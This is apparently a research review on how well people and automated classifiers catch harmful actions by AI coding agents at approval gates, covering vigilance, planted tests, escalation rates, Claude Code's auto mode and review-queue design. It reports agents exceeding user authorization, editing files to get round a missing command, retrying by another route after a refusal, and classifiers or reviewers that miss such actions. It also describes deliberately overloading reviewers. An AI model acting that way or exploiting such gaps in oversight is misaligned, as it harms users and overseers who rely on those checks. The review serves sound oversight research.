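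The idea of planted tests predates airport X-ray screening. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, quotes Broadbent, who noted in 1964 that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones for people monitoring radar and for factory inspectors. Neil, Thomas and Baker (2007) proposed something similar for people who watch security cameras.

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses fake threat images to test its officers and keep them attentive, according to its page *Threat Image Projection*. Managers check the scores every month, and officers who fall below a secret pass mark must retrain, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors. GAO also recommended that the TSA collect complete results from its airports and analyze them nationally.

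It is harder to tell whether the fakes help screeners find real weapons. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that did not. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. But the performance data are secret, so outside researchers can't easily check how large the benefit is.

These scores probably overstate how well screeners detect real threats. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of these images from one European airport. The screeners considered 34% of them unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, and in others it lay where no attacker would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners considered 65% of the images unrealistic when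 the fake lay among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was inside a bag.

Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the fakes. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. The two figures come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much the fakes overstate screeners' performance. Still, a high score on planted items is weak evidence that a screener would stop a real attacker. The TSA also sends people through checkpoints with prohibited items about 6,500 times a year, according to GAO.

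The scores are more useful for comparing screeners. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that screeners who find more of the fakes also do better on a separate certification test.

### Bursts of common targets

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues published seven attempts to stop people from missing rare targets. Peltier and Becker describe the ideas behind them:

- having two people work on the same search;
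- making people answer more slowly;
- adding common targets to help people find the rare ones;
- having people search for several kinds of target, some rarer than others;
- putting more than one target in a picture;
- making targets common for a short stretch.

Peltier and Becker report that only the last of these raised detection. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, mention a partial exception. People found a rare tool more often when another kind of tool was common, but including a water bottle in 44% of the pictures did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%.

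In the version that worked, people practiced on 300 simulated luggage X-rays and then, without feedback, searched 1,000 more, 2% of which contained a target. From time to time, they also searched a burst of 40 images, half of which contained a target, and learned after each answer whether they were right. The bursts kept the miss rate for the rare targets as low as the miss rate within the bursts. They also increased false alarms, and sensitivity stayed about the same, so people had mainly become more willing to report a target.

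Later studies tried bursts with baggage screeners and cytologists, who look for abnormal cells under a microscope. In both groups, the bursts loosened the criterion and also raised sensitivity. But Chen and Howe note that a burst's effect wears off over a few dozen items. A reviewer with a queue of 200 agent actions would need several bursts a day.

False feedback has a similar effect. In an experiment that Peltier and Becker describe, researchers told people that they had missed a target on 20% of the pictures they had correctly judged to be empty. Hits and false alarms both rose. An employer who tried this would be deceiving reviewers about their own work, and a reviewer who checked one of the supposed misses would find out.

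Watching people has a much smaller effect. The cameras in Miyazaki's tool-search experiment loosened the students' criterion only a little, from 1.24 to 1.19 at 2% prevalence. Making the tools common did far more, cutting misses from about a third to 6%. Recording who approved each agent action may be useful for other reasons, but it probably won't make reviewers much more careful.

### Tests scattered through the work

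Bursts take reviewers away from their real work, so Becker and colleagues tested whether planted items would work as well when scattered among the real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. Each student searched two sets of 250 real displays, with a T in 10% of each set. The researchers added 50 extra displays, with feedback, to one of the two sets. Some students saw these in a single burst, with a T in half of them, while the others saw them at random points, with a T in all 50. Both versions raised the hit rate on the real displays by about the same amount.

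The benefit depended on which targets the researchers planted. In the second experiment, people searched for a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, people found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os, and vice versa. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that people looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen planted most often, which may explain the difference.

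A fourth experiment tested whether feedback was necessary. Planted targets raised the overall hit rate from 69% to 74%, and they helped even without feedback. But the hit rate for the letter that made up only a fifth of the planted targets improved only among people who got feedback. Becker and colleagues recommend giving feedback, partly because a person who misses a planted target and isn't told has no reason to think targets are common.

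False alarms stayed below about 2% throughout. Becker and colleagues take this as a sign that people had become better at finding targets, not just readier to report them. The eye movements support that, but false alarms were so rare that a greater readiness to report targets could also have raised hits without visibly raising false alarms.

In the first experiment, the scattered tests raised the share of displays containing a target from 10% to 25%. The same share would be impractical at an approval gate. If one action in 200 is bad, someone would have to add about 65 fake bad actions to every 200 real ones to reach 25%, and about 21 to reach 10%. One or two fake actions a day would give a manager useful data but would hardly change how common bad actions seem.

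Chen and Howe tested whether planted targets are a better use of effort than a second reader. Many breast-screening services have two radiologists read every mammogram and a third settle disagreements. Chen and Howe imitated this with students searching pictures of visual noise, 4% of which contained a target. They compared it with a version in which only one student made the first search of each picture. This freed enough time to add about 70 pictures with planted targets for every 100 real ones, so 44% of all pictures contained a target. The students knew about the planted targets and got feedback on them.

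The planted targets probably raised the hit rate in both experiments. In the first, where the target was a letter, sensitivity may have risen a little. In the second, where the target was a fuzzy oval meant to resemble a tumor, false alarms almost tripled to about 20% and sensitivity did not improve. Chen and Howe had hoped to test the method in a clinical trial but concluded that they could not recommend one. With only seven pairs of first searchers, the experiments could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

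A false alarm does less harm at an approval gate than in a cancer clinic, so a looser criterion might be worthwhile there. But refusing 20% of benign actions would mean about 40 needless refusals in the developer's day.

### What does a second reviewer add?

Early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands and missed the other 83%. Suppose two such people review every action, either can stop it, and they make their mistakes independently. Both will miss a dangerous command about 69% of the time (0.83 × 0.83), so together they will catch about 31%.

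Two reviewers will catch fewer dangerous commands if they tend to miss the same ones. The table shows what happens if people can recognize only some dangerous commands from what is on the screen and always miss the rest. In every row, one reviewer catches 17% of all dangerous commands.

| Dangerous commands that people can recognize | Chance that one reviewer catches a recognizable command | Caught by two reviewers |
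|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 31% |
| Half | 34% | 28% |
| A quarter | 68% | 22% |
| 17% | 100% | 17% |

In the last row, the second reviewer adds nothing because both reviewers see only the text of the push, not whether its destination is public. Both will approve it however hard they concentrate.

*Errors in visual search* supports this distinction. People missed clearly visible targets almost at random, so a second look should often help, but they missed more of the hard-to-see targets repeatedly. Anthropic's experiment is consistent with this, since its testers stopped almost nothing beyond what the classifier stopped.

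A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each person independently refuses 3% of benign actions, two people refuse 5.9%, or about 12 in the developer's day instead of six. A single reviewer with the testers' early sensitivity who refused 5.9% of benign actions would catch about 26% of dangerous ones. So one person could get about two thirds of the gain from 17% to 31% by refusing more often.

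Better information can help more than a second reviewer. In the experiment with four approval screens, volunteers who saw a short description refused 45% of bad actions and 8.3% of benign ones. If two of them worked independently and either could refuse an action, they would refuse 70% of bad actions and 16% of benign ones. Volunteers working alone who saw the consequences spelled out refused 76% and 14%.

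### Knowing that someone else will check

Two reviewers can also catch less than expected because each relies on the other. Psychologists call this social loafing. People tend to put less effort into a shared task, especially when nobody can tell who did what or when their work only duplicates someone else's.

In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) tested this with a search task that imitated mammography. People looked for the letter E in noisy images, some of which contained a similar-looking F. They uncovered each image by moving the mouse over it, so Cymek could measure how much they searched and for how long. Some worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair.

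In the first experiment, inspectors could not see their partner's answers. They searched as thoroughly as people working alone. The pairs were fictitious, but Cymek combined the results of first and second inspectors to see what a pair would have found:

| | Working alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 40% | 71% |
| False alarms in 320 images | 1.6 | 3.0 |

Two independent people who each found 40% of the targets would together find 64%. The pairs did better than this because their members happened to find more individually, about 50% and 46%. Two independent inspectors with those rates would find 73%, so the pairs' mistakes were close to independent. This makes sense when every target is findable and people miss some because they are hurrying.

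In the second experiment, second inspectors saw marks that they thought their partner had made. The marks were correct for the first 240 images but omitted all nine targets in the last 80. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. They found an average of 3.1 of those nine targets, while first inspectors found 4.0, though chance could easily explain that difference.

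Second inspectors were not significantly faster than people working alone, who took 7.6 seconds. Part of the gap may have come from first inspectors trying harder because they expected someone to see their work. Pairs still found 67% of the last nine targets, so seeing the first inspector's marks did not make the second check useless.

Loafing seems to be worse when people have other things to do. Cymek describes an earlier experiment in which people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second inspectors who could see a reliable partner's ratings checked much less. In a study of people monitoring an automated chemical plant, pairs together checked no more of the system's decisions than one person alone. A developer with a bug to fix is more like these people than like someone who only inspects images. A developer who knows that a security team will look at every push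 may stop looking themselves.

The obvious precaution is to hide the first reviewer's decision from the second until both have answered, but then the second can't look into what worried the first. In mammography, one study that Cymek cites found slightly more cancers when the second reader did not know the first reader's decision, but also slightly more false alarms. In the wider research on double reading, some studies found a small gain in cancers detected, while others found no gain or one that came with many false alarms.

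The English trial that supplied the mammography data on time spent reading tested another way to keep two readers from missing the same cases. In half of the batches, both readers viewed the mammograms in the same order. In the other half, the second reader viewed them in reverse, so cases that came late for one reader came early for the other. The main result, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues published in 2016, covered nearly 1.2 million women. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order, a difference that chance could easily produce in a trial of that size.

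That result fits the finding that the readers' detection held steady over a session, since opposite orders can help only if people get worse. Even for reviewers who decline as steeply as Anthropic's testers did, the average gain would be small. Suppose each reviewer sees half of the dangerous commands early in a session and catches 17% of them, then sees the other half late and catches 5%. Two independent reviewers would together catch 20% if they worked in the same order and 21% if they worked in opposite orders. At a live approval gate, the second reviewer can't work backward because the agent's later actions don't exist yet.

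### Planting a bad action among an agent's requests

Anthropic's experiment was a planted test. A company could run such tests routinely by having its approval software display a fake request and discard it whatever the reviewer answers. The fake should never reach the agent, which might otherwise change its plans because something it had not proposed was refused. If the fake replaced a real request on the screen, the reviewer would still have to judge the real one afterward.

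Realistic fakes are harder to make for agent actions than for luggage, because a careful reviewer can investigate an action as well as look at it. Developers who check the destination of a planted push will recognize the test if the repository doesn't exist, and these are the reviewers a company should reward. The fake also has to fit the task. A request to delete a customer database would look odd from an agent that is correcting spelling mistakes on a website. Companies could adapt real incidents, changing the names of files and repositories to match the project.

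The bad action must also break a clear rule. If careful reviewers could disagree about an action, approving it is weak evidence of whether someone was paying attention.

Planted actions should cover many kinds of harm, because the experiments with Ts and Os suggest that practice on one kind may not help with another. A reviewer who often sees fake deletions may look for deletions first and pay no more attention to leaks. Becker and colleagues think varied examples might help people find a whole category of targets, such as weapons, but this still needs testing.

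Scoring individual reviewers takes a lot of data. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling results and using a large, representative set of fake threats. With one planted action on each of 20 working days in a month, a reviewer who catches half of bad actions could easily score anywhere from 6 to 14. A manager who retrained everyone scoring below 10 would mostly be responding to luck. The manager should also check how often each reviewer refuses benign actions, since a reviewer can catch more planted actions by refusing more of everything.

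Planted tests suit queue reviewers better than users. Queue reviewers can treat the tests as part of the job, and their employer can tell them that tests are coming, as Chen and Howe told their students. For users, every test is another interruption from a tool that already prompts them too often, so some would turn the prompts off.

A flagrant fake, such as a command to wipe the production database, could also affect how the reviewer judges the next real request. If the attempt were real, the reviewer would have good reason to distrust the agent and read its next request more closely. Once a message explains that the command was a test, the reviewer no longer has that reason, but the next request may still seem mild by comparison. This argument is by analogy, but it suggests that a flagrant fake is more likely than a real flagrant action to make reviewers lenient. Subtler fakes carry less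 of this risk, and they also test whether people read past the first line of a request.

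## How many agent actions should reach a person?

Probably only a few actions a day should reach a user who has other work to do. People seem to catch fewer bad actions as requests pile up, and in the one direct comparison, an automated filter caught far more than people did. But the filter also makes mistakes, and someone who knows the project could catch some of them, so which actions reach that person matters at least as much as how many.

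### A reviewer with limited capacity

The escalation rate is the share of an agent's actions that an automated filter sends to a person. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to show how raising this rate could make an agent less safe. A filter that sends too few actions lets dangerous ones run without review, but a reviewer who receives too many gets tired and approves dangerous ones anyway.

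Turan assumes that a reviewer's reliability r, the chance that they catch a dangerous action, depends on how many reviews ℓ they have done:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer catches every dangerous action in their first C reviews, where C is their capacity. Each further review lowers their chance of catching one by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 has a 50% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 50th review and a 20% chance from the 65th on.

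Turan applied this formula to 125 coding-agent actions that rules or a language model had scored for risk. The filter sent the person every action that scored at or above a threshold, and Turan varied the threshold to find the best escalation rate.

| Capacity (C) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through when the person sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
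| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to the person was worse in all three cases. But no people took part, and Turan says the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. A real reviewer makes mistakes even when fresh.

The best rates in the table are a poor guide to the rates in a real queue. Turan counted 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous, so even a perfect filter would have sent 66% of the actions to a person. If one action in 200 were dangerous, the same filter would send 0.5%.

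The general worry about overload doesn't depend on these numbers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene, among other failures. Someone could also overload reviewers deliberately so that they approve a harmful request among many harmless ones.

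### The calculation with measured catch rates

Suppose a person catches 17% of bad actions during the first 50 requests and 5% after that, roughly as Anthropic's testers did. If one bad action appears at random among 100 requests, the person has an 11% chance of catching it. Among the 200 actions in the developer's day, the chance is 8%.

Suppose a filter flags 89% of bad actions, as Anthropic's classifier did in the same study, and a fresh person makes the final decision. If that person rejects only 17% of the bad actions flagged, the two together stop about 15% of all bad actions (0.89 × 0.17). A perfect filter would raise this only to 17%. Turan's fresh reviewer catches everything, so the same filter would stop 89% in the simulation. A rested reviewer therefore looks much more valuable in the simulation than Anthropic's results suggest.

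A poor filter can be worse than none, because the person never sees the bad actions it misses. With these catch rates, a filter has to flag about 65% of bad actions before a fresh person reviewing only the flagged actions catches more of the bad ones than someone who judges all 100 actions.

The 15% may be too low because filtering makes bad actions much more common among those the person sees. In a separate test on its employees' work, Anthropic found that an earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If one action in 200 is bad, 10,000 actions include 50 bad ones. A filter with these error rates would flag about 45 of them, along with about 40 harmless actions. The developer would get fewer than two requests a day, and about half would be for bad actions.

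At that prevalence, people should be more willing to refuse actions. In the experiment with four approval screens, half the actions broke the user's instructions, and volunteers caught between 45% and 76% of them, depending on the screen. The table includes a reviewer who does as well as the volunteers did.

| Who decides | Requests per 10,000 actions | Bad actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A person judges everything, in sessions of 100 | 10,000 | 11% |
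| The filter flags actions and a fresh person decides | about 85 | 15% |
| The same, with a person as alert as the volunteers | about 85 | 40% to 67% |
| The filter blocks actions on its own | 0 | 89% |
| The filter blocks actions and a person judges the rest | about 9,900 | nearly 90% |

Letting a person overrule the filter can only reduce the share of bad actions stopped. In return, the person can release the 40 or so harmless actions that the filter would have blocked. That is a small benefit if the agent can usually do the same thing another way.

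### How Claude Code decides without asking

In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier can block an action without asking anyone. Anthropic's documentation sets out the order of decisions, which has some exceptions:

1. The user's own rules apply first. They can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode ignores rules so broad that they would let the agent run almost any code.
2. Claude Code allows actions that only read information, and edits to files in the project folder.
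3. The classifier judges nearly everything else, including most shell commands.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try something else.

The classifier's first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans toward blocking. Its second stage reasons at more length about anything the first has flagged. In Anthropic's original tests, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of real overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. That miss rate is based on only 52 overeager actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

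A company could send everything the first stage flags to a person. On the 200-action day, that person would get about 18 requests, and about one in 19 would be bad. This would be a reasonable compromise if the reviewer reads carefully, but if the reviewer catches bad actions only as often as the testers did, it would stop far fewer of them than letting the second stage decide.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and tool outputs from the classifier. This prevents the agent's arguments for an action, and hostile instructions on web pages, from influencing the classifier's decision. But it means the classifier may be unable to distinguish a computing job name the agent looked up from one it made up.

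Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Random false alarms would rarely cause this, since at a rate of 0.4% it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to produce 20. It is more likely that the agent keeps trying something dangerous or that the classifier lacks some fact about the company's systems.

Those two situations call for opposite answers. Anthropic tells users that repeated blocks usually mean missing context, and this advice may encourage them to approve the action. Approving it also turns automatic review back on, which gives an impatient user a second reason to approve. No study found so far measures how well people judge these requests.

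### Where automated review fails

The classifier has improved since its release. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work to see which ones the classifier would miss. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository was public. Across the attacks Apollo had shared and a set it had withheld, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the withheld set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught.

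These were deliberate attacks, so the 7% doesn't measure how often the classifier misses an honest agent's mistakes. Anthropic also compared flagged sessions from real work, and the classifier did better there too. That comparison is closer to everyday use, but those users chose their own mode.

An independent test produced much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 ambiguous instructions, such as a request to cancel an old job on a computing cluster where several jobs had similar names. Each instruction covered some targets but not others. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorized. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, or 81%.

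Part of the problem was that the classifier did not check 93 of the actions, because they were edits to project files. Anthropic exempts such edits on the grounds that developers can review them and undo them with version control. But some files in the test controlled live jobs or stored data. When the usual command for a task was missing, the agent edited those files directly. Of the 93 edits, 51 were unauthorized.

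The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did judge. It blocked 30% of the unauthorized ones and 32% of the authorized ones, so overall it did no better than blocking at random (d′ of about zero). It distinguished the two better on some tasks, such as job cancellation, where auto mode blocked 15 of 32 unauthorized actions and only 6 of 57 authorized ones.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their miss rate with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also tested the version available in April, before Anthropic's improvements in August. A language model decided which actions were unauthorized, and a person who checked 50 of its decisions agreed with 44.

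The test did not compare the classifier with human reviewers. A user would often know which job was theirs, so they might have done much better on the actions that confused the classifier, but only if they read the job's name before approving. If such cases were common, a filter this weak would fall far short of the 65% needed for a human reviewer behind it to be useful.

Giving the filter better information can help with some of these failures. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. A language model then compares the effects with the user's task to decide whether to allow the command. If Caper blocks the command, it restores the workspace to its earlier state.

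A command's text may not reveal what it does. In one example, the same command to clear out old build files removes only those files in one project but deletes the source code in another. To test Caper and six existing systems, the researchers hid harmful behavior inside tools that an agent had good reason to run. Harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of the other systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless. The comparison with Claude Code's auto mode used a different company's model as the classifier, so it tests auto mode's method better than it tests Anthropic's product.

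Caper can undo only what happens inside its isolated workspace, so it cuts off network access. It can report that a push tried to contact a particular server, but running the push in isolation wouldn't show who can read the repository on that server.

In October 2026, Anthropic decided to make auto mode the default in most Claude apps, but the data it published with the decision cover only Claude Code. They don't show how well automatic review works when the main risk is that the agent sends a customer the wrong message.

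### Which actions should a person judge?

A request is worth making if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the cost of the interruption. If nothing else would stop the action, this means

p × h × L > t

where p is the chance that the action is bad, h is the chance that the person refuses a bad one, L is the loss if it goes ahead, and t is the cost of asking. The table gives the lowest p that justifies a request costing half a minute of work.

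| Loss if a bad action goes ahead | Person catches 17% | Person catches 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One hour of work | 1 in 20 | 1 in 6 |
| 100 hours of work | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 600 |

It is therefore rarely worth asking a person to approve an edit that takes an hour to repair, but a request may be justified for an action that could set work back by weeks, even if that action is very unlikely to be bad. The calculation leaves out the chance that the person needlessly refuses a good action, and the effect of each request on their attention to later ones. Both are reasons to ask less often than the table suggests.

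*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, lets agents take low-risk, reversible actions alone, but has them notify an operator of medium-risk actions and wait for approval before taking high-risk or irreversible ones. If nobody answers an approval request in time, it should go to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default.

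The hard part is deciding which tier an action belongs in. A deleted file can be restored if a backup exists, and pushed code is much harder to take back if strangers can copy it. A system that sorts actions by command name alone would misclassify both. Anthropic's exemption for project edits is also a judgment about reversibility, and it failed in Ji and colleagues' test when a file controlled something outside the project's code.

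Some companies already reserve certain actions for people. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who turns auto mode off when working on production infrastructure and checks each call by hand. A manager at the health technology company Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, had earlier built a filter that approved about 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person. At that rate, a person would receive about 20 requests in a 200-action day.

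Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, but its testers' low catch rate gives some reason to doubt that advice. The advice makes more sense for a reviewer who knows the system, has few requests to read and has set aside time to read them. Anthropic concedes that replacing careful manual approval with the classifier is arguably a step backward.

But the person's review should add to the classifier's check, not replace it. In the documented order, a user's rule that requires a prompt applies before the classifier does. A developer who adds such a rule for every push and then approves by reflex could therefore reduce protection. It would be safer for the classifier to check each push first and for the person to see only those it allows. If the classifier stopped 89% of bad pushes and an attentive developer stopped half of the rest, together they would stop about 94%.

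Standing rules can also reduce requests, but Yan's participants caught fewer overreaches when they set rules in advance than when they judged every action. Rules that forbid actions are safer than rules that allow them, because an overly broad ban causes delay, while an overly broad permission can cause damage. A formal rule is also more reliable than an instruction in the conversation. Claude Code's classifier applies instructions such as "don't push", but Anthropic warns that they can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation.

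A sandbox avoids many approval requests by limiting what the agent can reach. An agent without access to the production database can't delete it, so nobody has to notice the attempt. Willison favors this approach because he doubts that a classifier could recognize every malicious package an agent might run. However, Anthropic notes that people have to configure each new capability and that network access weakens the isolation. An approval gate is most useful when an agent has to reach outside the sandbox, for example to push code.

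Approving a whole plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. Claude Code users are much more willing to reject plans than individual actions, so plan review is a good time to question the agent's approach. But a plan can't cover what the agent will do when something unexpected happens. The agent that tried to publish a report on a public site did so only after its first upload failed, so someone could have approved a sensible plan and had no chance to prevent the attempt.

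### Would fewer requests make people worse reviewers?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising automation weakens the abilities that supervision requires. As a system does more by itself, people get less practice at the work and lose track of what the system is doing, so they are badly prepared when they have to step in. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

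They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorize steps in a process that is still running. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, because people seldom study explanations closely and may trust a system more just because it provides them.

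If developers train future agents on what people approve, the agents could learn from careless approvals to produce plans that are easy to skim and accept. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility, but don't show that it has happened.

Their proposals are compatible with sending people fewer requests. They recommend automated checks before human review and clear limits on what an agent may do alone. They also suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work so that a person can review related changes together. Batch review suits edits that a developer can still undo, but it comes too late for a push to a public repository.

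The disagreement is mainly over whether filtering is enough. Mitchell and colleagues want reviewers to do some of the underlying work without AI, take breaks and rotate between tasks. They also want employers to separate reviewers from people who benefit when an action goes ahead, and to stop rewarding sheer output. Working without AI plausibly helps reviewers keep their skills, but much of their evidence concerns other uses of AI, such as essay writing. It doesn't show that answering more permission prompts maintains those skills, and a developer who clicks "approve" 200 times a day gets little practice at finding mistakes.

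Very infrequent requests could still make reviews less reliable. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. A developer who returns after three hours has to work out what the agent has been doing before they can judge its next step. This person is perfectly reliable under Turan's formula because they have done no reviews. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, reliability might instead start low, rise as the reviewer becomes familiar with the work, and then fall as requests accumulate. Nobody has measured such a curve for agent actions.

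A queue reviewer can probably handle many more requests than a user can. Reviewing is their job, and the English mammogram readers showed no clear loss of detection over 200 cases. But reviewing 200 obviously harmless actions would be a poor use of their time. They would do more good reviewing actions that are hard for a filter to classify, provided they can look up the facts the filter lacked.

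## How should the items in a review queue be ordered and shown?

Reviewers should probably see an agent's actions together, in the order the agent proposed them, with a statement of each action's consequences that doesn't come from the agent. The evidence for including that statement is limited, and the evidence on order is weaker. No study found so far compares different orders of the same agent actions, so the predictions about order below rest on analogy with other kinds of judgment.

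### Five ways to order 20 actions

Suppose a filter sends a reviewer 20 actions from five coding agents. Two are flagrant: one agent tried to delete a production database, and another tried to post customer records on a public website. Another action is a push of private code to a public repository, which the filter rated as only slightly risky. The other 17 are harmless.

| Order | Contrast | Carry-over | Habit | Context |
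|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Depends on what happens to come before | Depends on what happens to come before | Harmless runs form by chance | Keeps the time order but mixes sessions |
| Most severe first | Makes everything after the flagrant actions look milder | Strong at first, perhaps gone by the end | Long harmless run at the end | Loses the session's history |
| By type | Stronger, because neighbors are alike | Stronger, because neighbors are alike | Many similar prompts in a row | Easy to compare like with like, but loses the session's history |
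| By agent session | Strongest when an agent retries in a milder form | Strongest, and often justified | Depends on how long each session is | Keeps the session's history |
| Random | Spread evenly over the actions | Spread evenly over the actions | Harmless runs form by chance | Loses the session's history |

Severity is a poor reason to review an action sooner when the action is held at an approval gate, because it does no harm while it waits, except by delaying the work. Content platforms put the most severe posts first partly because a post can spread while it waits. Held actions are better ordered by how much the delay would hold up the work.

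Sorting by severity also puts the push late in the queue, after both flagrant actions and a run of harmless ones, because the filter gave it a low score. By then, a reviewer who knows that the list is sorted has another reason to relax. People are most useful for catching actions that the filter scored too low, and this order puts those actions among the ones that seem safest.

In random order, the worst action comes before an average of 9.5 other actions, instead of all 19. The push has a 10% chance of coming directly after a flagrant action. But random order doesn't make a reviewer less biased. Wang and Pananjady point out that it is fairer on average, but that any single sequence still puts some items at a disadvantage. Random order is most useful for measuring order effects.

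Grouping actions by type makes it easier to hold similar ones to the same standard, but it can separate steps that are harmful only in combination. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer has to see the earlier step to know that the request breaks the user's instructions.

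Grouping by session keeps those two steps together. It also helps when an agent tries again after a refusal. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set. Seeing the refused request beside the new attempt could make the new one look mild by contrast, but it also gives the reviewer good reason to be suspicious. Grouping by session seems the best choice because the context certainly helps, while the contrast effect is only possible.

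An agent that stops for each approval has only one action waiting at a time, so the user of a single agent can't choose the order. Grouping by session then means showing the agent's earlier actions beside the current one.

### Could a company schedule around the bias?

Scheduling researchers have tried something similar for restaurant inspectors, who cite more violations after visiting a bad kitchen and fewer as the day goes on. *Food inspector scheduling with outcome and daily-schedule effects* looks for the order of visits that best balances accuracy, consistency and the inspector's workload. It expresses each bias as a formula that depends on the order. Even 20 items can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10^18 ways, so checking every order is impractical. For large problems, the paper uses tabu search, which makes small changes to a schedule and avoids returning to recent ones.

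The method worked efficiently on 135 computer-generated problems with up to 50 establishments and 10 workdays. These tests show that a computer can find good schedules if the formulas are right, but not that real inspectors would find more violations.

Companies don't yet have the right formulas for ordering a review queue. A company should follow a flagrant action with a doubtful one if the flagrant action makes reviewers more alert, but with a harmless one if it makes the next action look milder. The wrong choice would lead reviewers to miss more bad actions. The company would also need to know how severe each action was before anyone had reviewed it, and the filter's scores are least reliable for subtle actions.

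Even with the right formulas, ordering a queue for accuracy can make reviews less consistent. Placing a doubtful push after a flagrant action might make reviewers more likely to catch the push, but they would check an identical one elsewhere in the queue less carefully. Until someone has measured the effect in agent review, a company has little reason to give up a session's chronological order for one designed to improve detection.

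### An account that doesn't come from the agent

Most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Products usually reserve richer displays, such as a preview of the changes to a file, for edits and whole plans.

The experiment with four approval screens tested a richer display for single actions. Its fourth screen relied on a monitor that records what the agent does rather than what it says it does, and tracks which files the agent made from which others. In the invoice example, the screen quotes the user's instruction and states that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows. The screen doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the instruction with what the agent did. The reviewer can also open the records behind the statement.

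Volunteers who saw this screen answered 82% of questions about the actions correctly, compared with 77% for those who saw the same facts as a log and 57% for those who saw only a short description. They took a median of 33 seconds per decision, five seconds less than the log group but twice as long as the short-description group. At that speed, 20 actions take 11 minutes and 200 take almost two hours.

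The screen did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 of these bad actions whether they saw the statement or the log. The volunteers also saw only correct statements. In a separate test, the monitor missed 13 of 120 violations, so a real reviewer would sometimes see a reassuring screen for a bad action. The researchers want to test whether people notice when a statement is wrong.

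A clearer display can also make people too confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people checked the answers of a web-browsing agent. A new interface listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In the same project, people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

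The agent's own summary is therefore a poor basis for approval. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking such summaries against the raw logs. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* gives a similar warning about risk labels. Hostile text that the agent has read could cause a language model to label a request low-risk, so AWS recommends that fixed rules determine the final label. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts also show whether an action can be undone, which would help a reviewer decide where to spend those 33 seconds.

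### Examples, comparisons and ratings

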